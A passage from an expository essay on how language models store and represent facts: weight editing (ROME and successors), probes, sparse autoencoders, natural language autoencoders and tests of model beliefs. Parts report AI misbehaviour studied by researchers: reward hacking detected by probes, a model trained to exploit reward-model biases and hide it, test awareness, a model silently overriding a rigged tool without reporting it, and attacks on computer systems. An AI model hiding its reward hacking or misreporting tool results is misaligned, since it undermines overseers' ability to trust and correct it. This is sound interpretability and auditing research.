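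C protects the other facts. In the two-weight example, if C contains only the first two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75) and Λ is 2, so the formula gives (2, −1.5), the clean change. If C also includes the third key, the formula gives about (2, −0.59), which moves the second answer from −1 to about −0.27 and the third from −2 to about −2.59. The formula minimizes the total squared disturbance, but that minimum is not always zero.

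For the main test Meng and colleagues wrote thousands of false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They asked the same of reworded prompts. They also checked neighbouring facts, which concern similar subjects for whom the old answer is true and should remain so. These are the percentages for GPT-2:

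| | New answer preferred | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changed neighbouring facts too or failed to carry over to new wordings. ROME did well on both counts, and lowered the score on neighbouring facts by less than three points. The edited model wrote that Curie often collaborated with "a fellow physician", but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, an error GPT-2 had made before the edit. Budding cites an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, after which the model described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower.

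This is the best early evidence that a language model can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, since one change altered the model's answers to many wordings of a prompt. But the reworded prompts all kept the subject's name, so the shared cause might belong to the name "Pierre Curie" rather than to the fact about his profession. Edits also worked in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle did not change its answer when it was asked for Seattle's famous landmark.

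### Where tracing points and where editing works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had located the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts learned by GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, through its layers, then tried to edit each fact at nine different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is, edits should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is strongest.

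Edits were not more successful in the layers where tracing had located a fact. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successors edit, but the edits still worked.

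The percentages make the case look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same with scores for reworded prompts and neighbouring facts, with GPT-2, and with other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, where knowing the location should help most, but tracing was hardly more useful.

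Their explanation is that a transformer builds up an answer over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, changed GPT-J's answers without changing its weights, by adding a list of numbers to its activations for a name. The model then described the mathematician Leonhard Euler as a composer of opera, although whatever its weights stored about him was still there. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the old fact was in the weights that changed, though it does show that those weights can control the answer.

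### Facts that follow from other facts

A person who learns that Prince had another brother will conclude that the brother's sister is Prince's sister. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a language model also changes the facts that follow from it. They used 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database, and 2,000 invented changes to older facts. To be fair to the editing methods, they counted only successful edits and test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

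After ROME edited a fact in GPT-2, the model got 26.5 per cent of the fact's logical consequences right. It got about 38 per cent right on questions that combine the new fact with another one, such as the profession of Prince's new sibling. Edits carried over better to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8 per cent right for every method and model tested. Cohen and colleagues got better results overall with the simplest alternative, which was to leave the weights alone and begin the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. For LLaMA, Meta's model with seven billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 points on average.

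Some of these failures would occur even without distributed storage. In a table of triplets, changing Prince's mother also leaves his siblings as they were, unless a program such as Cyc applies a rule to work them out. Another of the tests covered facts about the same subject that an edit should have left alone, such as Prince's mother after a change to his siblings. Changing one row of a table leaves the others intact, whereas only 37.6 per cent of these facts survived a ROME edit in GPT-2, which had answered all of them correctly before.

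### Editing current models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated these experiments on newer open models, and began by questioning the scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that many tests fed the model the correct beginning of the answer and cut its output off at the correct length. On Llama 3 8B, ROME succeeded with 98.7 per cent of single edits by that standard, but only 69.1 per cent when the model had to answer unaided and decide when to stop. The success rates of some other methods fell almost to zero. Often the model gave the new answer but kept writing and made it wrong, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". ROME's original score is also lenient, because it only compares two probabilities. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap for MEND, a method that trains a second network to propose changes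 to the weights. After 1,000 edits, MEND's success rate was 51.5 per cent when comparing probabilities and 1.8 per cent when the model had to write the answer.

Evidence supports the suspicion that an edit attaches an answer to a name, not to a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. When given the opening "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still continued with "English". All nine editing methods failed this way on all four sets of test data. Editing a model with the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English also made it answer "English". Unedited language models sometimes mishandle "not" too, but in these tests the word made hardly any difference, whether it appeared in the edit or in the later prompt.

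Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured how far such an answer spreads. After a ROME edit to the language model Qwen3.5-9B, they had the model complete a different statement about the same subject. It ranked the inserted answer above the correct one in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent before the edit. They argue that an edit specifies only the answer to one prompt, and that countless settings of the weights give that answer equally well but behave differently on other prompts, just as (2, 0) and (2, −1.5) both produced a 3. The setting an editor reaches can depend on trivial details. For example, ROME and its successors search for v\* with an inherited step size that produces abnormally large values. Reducing the step size improved an older method more than adding constraints that other researchers had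 designed to stop the spillover.

The same study found better results for implied facts. In an ordinary chat, Ye and colleagues asked the edited Qwen model questions that combine two facts. Its answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, against 6.4 for the unedited model. It usually wrote out the first step, which used the edited fact, and then used a fact it had learned before the edit for the second. The model worked out the implied facts when asked, much as Cyc would, and the edit had not rewritten them in the weights. The older tests had mostly given the model no room to work them out. Most answers either succeeded or failed completely, with 57 per cent getting full marks and 24 per cent getting none.

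Long series of edits did the most damage. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME's success rate after 1,000 successive edits was about 0.1 per cent, and the models had also lost nearly all the unrelated facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces such collapses to the problem in the two-weight example. If each edit protects the model's original keys but ignores those of earlier edits, it disturbs the earlier answers, and the total change to the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the formula also includes the earlier keys, the total change grows at worst in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The paper's own method, at least when it edits one layer, produces exactly the same weights as a single calculation over all the edits, and the total change then stays below a fixed limit.

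With that method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer in 91.3 per cent of cases after 10,000 edits. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.5 per cent after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5 per cent after all 10,000. But it gave the new answers for only 49 per cent of reworded prompts. *ALOE* (2026) introduces another editor with a similar weakness. Over series of up to 1,301 edits, it preserved at least 95 per cent of the new answers and 98 per cent of unrelated ones, but the edits carried over to at most 47 per cent of rewordings. The editors of 2026 largely no longer damage the model, but they often achieve this by storing an answer tied to particular wordings instead of a more general fact. All these results come from models with at most nine billion weights, so much larger models may behave differently.

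### Costly to find, hard to change cleanly

A distributed fact can still be found. The features for France and food were spread over both units, and simple arithmetic recovered them exactly. In real models, researchers have found activations that carry a particular fact and weights that control the answer, though this took many runs of the model for each fact. They have not found a single place for each fact. The same information can be in several layers, and the best place to change an answer may not be where the model normally gets it.

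Tracing also requires the experimenter to know the answer in advance and supply both "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "Seattle". These experiments can therefore locate a fact that the model is already known to have, but they can't list the facts stored in its weights. In that sense, the critics' premise that nobody can read a fact off the weights still holds.

Changing one fact without disturbing others is harder, and here the way networks store facts does matter. An edit can affect other facts because keys overlap, which superposition makes unavoidable once a network has more to store than it has dimensions. An editor that takes account of the other keys can limit the damage, but nobody has a complete list of those keys, or of all the prompts that should count as asking about the same fact. Editing has come much closer to this goal than Ramsey and colleagues had reason to expect in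 1990, but it still falls short. For example, after an edit to a person's mother tongue, the network can give the new language in reply to other questions about that person.

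## Reading a network's internal states

Causal tracing starts from a known answer, so anyone who wants to learn something new about a model needs another way to read its numbers. The activations show what information the network is working with as it processes one input. For the prompt about growing up in Athens, they probably carry something about Greece and nothing about the melting point of lead. The weights hold whatever the model has stored about both subjects, regardless of the input. The critics' premise was about reading weights, but most of the progress since 2020 has been in reading activations.

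### Attempts to read the weights

Anyone who has a copy of a model can look at its weights. The hard part is dividing them into pieces that mean something. One approach writes a matrix of weights as a sum of simpler matrices, in the hope that each does one job. Unfortunately, many different sums give the same matrix. With a slash between the rows:

(2, 0 / 0, 2) = (2, 0 / 0, 0) + (0, 0 / 0, 2)

(2, 0 / 0, 2) = (1, 1 / 1, 1) + (1, −1 / −1, 1)

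In the earlier example of a network with two units, a text about France set the units to (1, 1) and a text about food set them to (1, −1). Suppose the network then multiplies those numbers by this matrix. If we divide the matrix as in the lower line, only (1, 1 / 1, 1) affects the result for France, because (1, −1 / −1, 1) turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). For food, only (1, −1 / −1, 1) affects the result. If we divide it as in the upper line, both texts need both parts. The lower line describes this network better, but we can't tell that from the matrix alone, because it depends on which inputs the network receives. Researchers who decompose weights therefore look for a division in which each input needs only a few of the parts. The first attempts, in 2025, mostly dealt with toy networks whose builders knew the right division in advance.

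Language models can do some of this reading themselves. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the November 2026 paper *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* found that the best models, especially GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and change another network's weights when given them as plain text. Willison got one of the paper's examples to work with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on his laptop. But only a tiny network's weights fit into a prompt. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights would take several billion tokens to write out as text.

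Describing what fine-tuning changed is easier, because the original model gives a baseline to subtract. A common method of fine-tuning also keeps the change simple by building it from a handful of rows, much as ROME built its edit from one. Researchers have trained language models to predict from such a change how the fine-tuned model will behave. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out the main weakness of tools that learn from labelled examples: researchers can train them only where they already have the right answers. Even a perfect tool for describing fine-tuning changes would cover only what one round of fine-tuning added and leave out everything from pretraining.

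Nick Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up too early on neurons, the individual units of a network. In a feed-forward layer, each neuron corresponds to one of the memories that Geva and colleagues studied. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. InceptionV1, an image model, was one of the networks that had persuaded people of superposition. Almost no neuron in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. He also says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

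The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises Goodfire's evidence from language models. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, and most neurons seemed to do one nameable thing. The blogger thought the work was well thought through, but noted that nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether it carries over to models whose designs are secret. If it does, individual neurons would be a fairly good guide to what a network responds to. Knowing what each neuron responds to still wouldn't give researchers a list of facts, because each prediction draws on many neurons at once. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually have to run texts through the network and watch its activations.

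### Probes and the difference between present and used

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one piece of information. To make a probe for French, a researcher collects the activations h that a model produces for French texts and for other texts, then adjusts a list of weights w and a number b until the score

w · h + b

is above zero for the French texts and below zero for the rest. With GPT-2 this takes 1,600 multiplications per token, which is cheap enough to run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear signal in the activations that accompanies such cheating, and its probes can pick the signal up while the model is working.

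A signal that accompanies cheating is enough for an alarm. Showing that models "know" they are cheating, as the title says, requires more evidence, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Suppose that one unit is 1 for French texts and 0 for all others, and that every weight leading out of it is 0. A probe on that unit would always be right, but the unit would have no effect on the network's output. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output, which they call steering. If an outgoing weight were 3, raising the unit from 0 to 1 would add 3 to the input of the next unit, and the model might start to answer in French.

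A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. If French texts set two units to (0, 0) or (1, 1) and English texts set them to (0, 1) or (1, 0), the two units encode the language, but no weighted sum of them separates French from English. Probes can also test only for properties that their makers thought of and have labelled examples of, which becomes a serious problem when the label is "true".

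### Sparse autoencoders and the retreat from a full account

Researchers wanted a tool that would find the meaningful directions without labels, and from about 2023 they put much of their hope in sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input by way of an intermediate code. In a sparse one, the code has far more entries than the activation, but only a few of them may be active at a time:

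code = f(E · h + b), reconstruction = D · code + c

Here f sets negative numbers to zero, as in a feed-forward layer. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the reconstruction resemble h while penalizing active entries. Each column of D, usually called a feature, is a direction the autoencoder uses to rebuild activations. In the example with two units, successful training would give D the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the autoencoder would describe the activation (2, 0) as one part France and one part food.

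The training never requires that a feature mean anything to a person, so a person or, often, another language model has to name it from the texts on which it is most active. The usual test of the name is whether it predicts where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can pass this test by describing something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature does.

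Some researchers prefer tests that intervene on a network's internal states. Their main example is a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's models, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The tool they used to find these features, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, imitates the model's layers. The intervention showed that the model used the information the tool had found. Studying this one prompt took a great deal of human work.

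The reconstructions also left out much that the model evidently needed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time replaces the real activations at a single layer, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A full account would have to cover all the layers, and such losses can add up across them.

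In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on concrete tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to stop a Claude model from recognising that it was being tested. Simple steering had worked better than more complicated methods. Many of the field's founders had aimed for complete understanding, so this was a considerable retreat, though the newer tools are in some ways easier to use.

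### Turning an activation into English

A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary English as its intermediate code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced it in May 2026. They start from the model they want to study, the target, and choose one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They then adapt two copies of the target:

- The verbaliser is a full copy with a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a list of numbers. At one place in the prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go, the researchers insert an activation from the target. The copy writes four or five short passages about it, up to about 500 tokens in all.
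- The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the chosen layer. It reads the description, and a final learned step turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

The only measure of success is how close the guess comes. The reconstruction loss is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the target's activation, ĥ is the guess, and ‖ ‖² means squaring the differences between the two lists and adding them up. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way, by small corrections to its weights. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes the descriptions that led to better guesses more likely.

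The loss doesn't require the text to be readable English, or even to be related to the activation's meaning. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both copies first. They had another Claude model read passages of text and write summaries of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each passage breaks off. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Later training penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. This keeps the text readable, but the verbaliser learned how to describe a model's internal states from another model's guesses about them.

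They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error was 3, the score would be 0.7. After the head start the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became more informative about things the researchers could check, such as a user's occupation, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test the version for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent.

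To test whether the two copies were using a private code that looks like English, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only a little, so most of the information the reconstructor uses must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### A rabbit, a Russian and a rigged calculator

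Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

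Changing the activation changed what the model wrote, which is evidence that a probe alone can't provide. The intervention failed about as often as it worked, and some of the lines came out strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one, instead of adding a difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The rhyme may depend on several layers or tokens at once, much as facts did in editing experiments.

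The other well-known case concerns early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model switched to Russian, the user had mentioned vodka. That word does not seem to explain the switch, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. References to the language the model would switch to appeared well before the switch and were much more frequent than references to any other language.

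Because the references came so early and on such thin evidence, the team suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is better confirmation than the verbaliser's descriptions, however many and plausible, because the training data exist independently of the verbaliser. It confirms the team's guess about the cause, but not every statement the verbaliser made.

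In a third case, the model had to do a sum with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An analysis of its features supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the question.

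### What the verbaliser makes up

The descriptions also contain inventions. One description of the couplet about the carrot included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To see how such confabulations arise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out and check every claim about the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

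Training reduced the reconstruction error without reducing the rate of false claims. Removing a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. All these results concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text, but there is no such text for checking claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

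Activation oracles have a similar problem. An oracle is a verbaliser that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could move the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an invented explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find such inventions harder to spot than the verbaliser's, because the question already suggests what a plausible answer would look like. Their oracles were trained on one narrow set of examples, so better training might help.

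### Whose knowledge comes out

Even a correct description may come from the wrong place. A verbaliser is a language model with knowledge of its own, so if an activation reveals only that the input mentioned the United States, the verbaliser can add by itself that the currency is the dollar. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, looked for this in two older methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into an unmodified model, while LIT trains a model to answer questions from the activations for a whole text. They tested both on six kinds of question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and compared them with the same model answering from the original text, without any activations. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

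| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 38 | 64 |
| Ministral 8B | 61 | 27 | 68 |

A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method has read anything in the target beyond the input text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover that text from the activations. An ordinary model that saw only the recovered text got 82 per cent of the currency questions right, against 79 per cent for LIT. On questions about athletes' sports, it got 76 per cent right, against 84 per cent for LIT. In a further test, they gave the verbaliser and the target different knowledge. When the verbaliser had learned things that the target had not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

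They did not test natural language autoencoders, whose verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and therefore contains much the same knowledge. That makes it less likely to report knowledge the target lacks. It could still report something the target has stored but isn't using on this input, in which case the report would come from the weights rather than the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent had to find the common cause of a model's odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into recipes. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned of these biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts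 when it could read descriptions of the model's internal states but not the training data, and in less than 3 per cent when it had only other tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for single quirks, such as the chocolate, but not for the idea of a reward model's biases.

Some descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target model, so its own weights also held knowledge of the study, and the name might have come from them rather than from the activation. However, a verbaliser for a later layer, with the same starting weights, did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation made a difference. Where the name came from hardly matters to an auditor, because the target had the hidden knowledge either way, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what the target was using when it added the chocolate.

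### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's objection would apply even to a verbaliser that never borrowed from its own knowledge, because a description can identify the right activation and still be wrong about what the model is doing. A description might say that a state goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about apologetic words to find the right activation. If so, someone could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would drop only if the new wording happened to change the reconstructor's guess.

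Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, and they did no experiment of their own. It shows that a score of 0.8 is no evidence for or against a description being right about what a state does, but not that descriptions are often wrong. The argument seems hard to answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hardly dispute it, since they support their main cases by other means.

Those means are weakest where people most want to use the tool. To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each of its responses. They found signs of this on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The signs became more frequent when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and generally less frequent when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. Šekrst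 and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way, and nobody can look up what the model believes. Quine raised much the same difficulty about rules of grammar.

They suggest an easy remedy, which is to test every important claim the way the Anthropic team tested the one about the rabbit. An auditor would edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

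### What Anthropic uses these tools for

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a change at Anthropic similar to the one Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning will miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that call for an investigation, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

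Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly because models' reasoning may become less readable. Natural language autoencoders can do some of this inspection, and Anthropic has used them in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. It tries to confirm what they suggest by independent methods before fully trusting it. The autoencoders are not practical for large-scale monitoring during training, because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

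## Whether a model's answers report what it holds true

If a language model's answers reliably reported what it held true, researchers could simply ask it questions and would have much less need for probes or natural language autoencoders. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if the one who gives it holds it to be true. An answer can have either property without the other, so a model that gets the facts right may still not be reporting what it holds true.

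Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on his linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. They are right 99 per cent of the time, but this time they are wrong and he repeats their mistake. His call is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest but wrong, although he had all the information he needed. A third referee, who wants to cheat but has misjudged where the player stood, might make a call that is truthful but dishonest.

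Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as a best guess. If the question is about some quantity Y, the answer y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

where Pr stands for the speaker's own probabilities. Anyone who knows the facts can check whether an answer is truthful. Checking whether it is honest requires knowing the speaker's probabilities, and a language model may not have any.

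### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model trained to predict text might also come to track the truth in some areas, though they accept that it might not. Some critics hold that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system succeeds. They draw a comparison with evolution, which favored people who left descendants but also produced people who track the truth in some areas.

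*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), an early study, tested only whether a model's answers were consistent with one another. It followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had written that if we predict a raccoon's behaviour by the ordinary logic of belief, we might as well call its internal state a belief. The study fine-tuned models with about 100 million weights to answer questions or judge statements. On one set of questions about Wikipedia facts, the models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5 per cent of the time. On a harder set, about people, they did so only 25.8 per cent of the time. Consistency on the Wikipedia questions was 92 per cent where the original answer was correct and 61 per cent where it was wrong. This difference would be expected if some answers drew on something stable in the model and others were guesses.

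The results for logical consistency were more uneven. When the models correctly accepted a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they were right about the statements it implies, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6 per cent of the time. But when they rejected an implied statement, they also rejected the statement that implies it only 16.5 per cent of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had belief-like qualities to a limited extent.

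Herrmann and Levinstein think that behaviour alone is poor evidence. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings. On the other hand, researchers can examine and change a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. They therefore look for something inside the model that marks sentences as true or false, and set four standards for it, each a matter of degree:

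- Accuracy: it should mark true sentences as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, and give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: one way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job applicants alike.
- Use: the model should rely on it in working out what to write.

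The standard of use is close to what Davies required of tacit knowledge, and the standard of accuracy adds the link to truth that his account lacked. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable. They chose accuracy partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

There is some direct evidence that models use their internal representations of an answer when they respond. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave three open models false statements, such as that the capital of France is New York, and attributed them to an encyclopaedia or to an anonymous Reddit post. They used Patchscopes to measure how strongly the activations represented the right and the wrong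 answer while the model reasoned. Attributing a statement to the encyclopaedia strengthened the wrong answer more than attributing it to Reddit did. When the researchers amplified one of the two answers in the activations, the model's final answer matched it in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases. But by "belief" they mean any representation that guides the answer, whether or not the model holds it true. In a model that defers to the user, "New York" could guide the answer while another representation marks the statement as false.

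### One number behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* applied a much stricter behavioural test than rewording questions. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that one number should explain its estimate of the risk, its advice about testing and the bets it would accept.

They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game about hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 prompts. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets. For example, a model might be told to order a test if the risk is above 20 per cent, or that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it will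 win four points if the patient is ill and lose one otherwise. Someone who wants the best average result should order the test or take the bet in all three versions if the risk is above 20 per cent. A person who put the risk at 25 per cent would therefore say yes to all three, and no to the versions set at 33 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder call the degree of belief z and assume that the probability of saying yes to a given prompt depends on it as follows:

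logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Each prompt has its own α and β, estimated from other cases, and β must be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. For a new case, the researchers inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for the best models remained accurate when the fitting left out one of the three areas and one of the three ways of posing the decision. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable improvement.

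Weak models did much worse. Their answers tended to rise and fall with z, but noisily, and they often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the paper plots, came closest to the thresholds it was given. In the best models, the answer to a plain request for a probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Hase and colleagues' doubts about models with 100 million weights therefore don't apply to recent models, at least for single yes-or-no questions of this kind.

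Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs exactly when we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. On that view, these results come close to settling whether the models have beliefs on the tasks tested. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The test also can't detect a consistent lie. If something in the model represented a patient's risk as 40 per cent but all 16 answers treated it as 5 per cent, the inferred z would be about 5 per cent, and the model would pass.

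In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model's degree of belief therefore depends partly on its weights and partly on the text it has just written.

### Five plain facts under pressure

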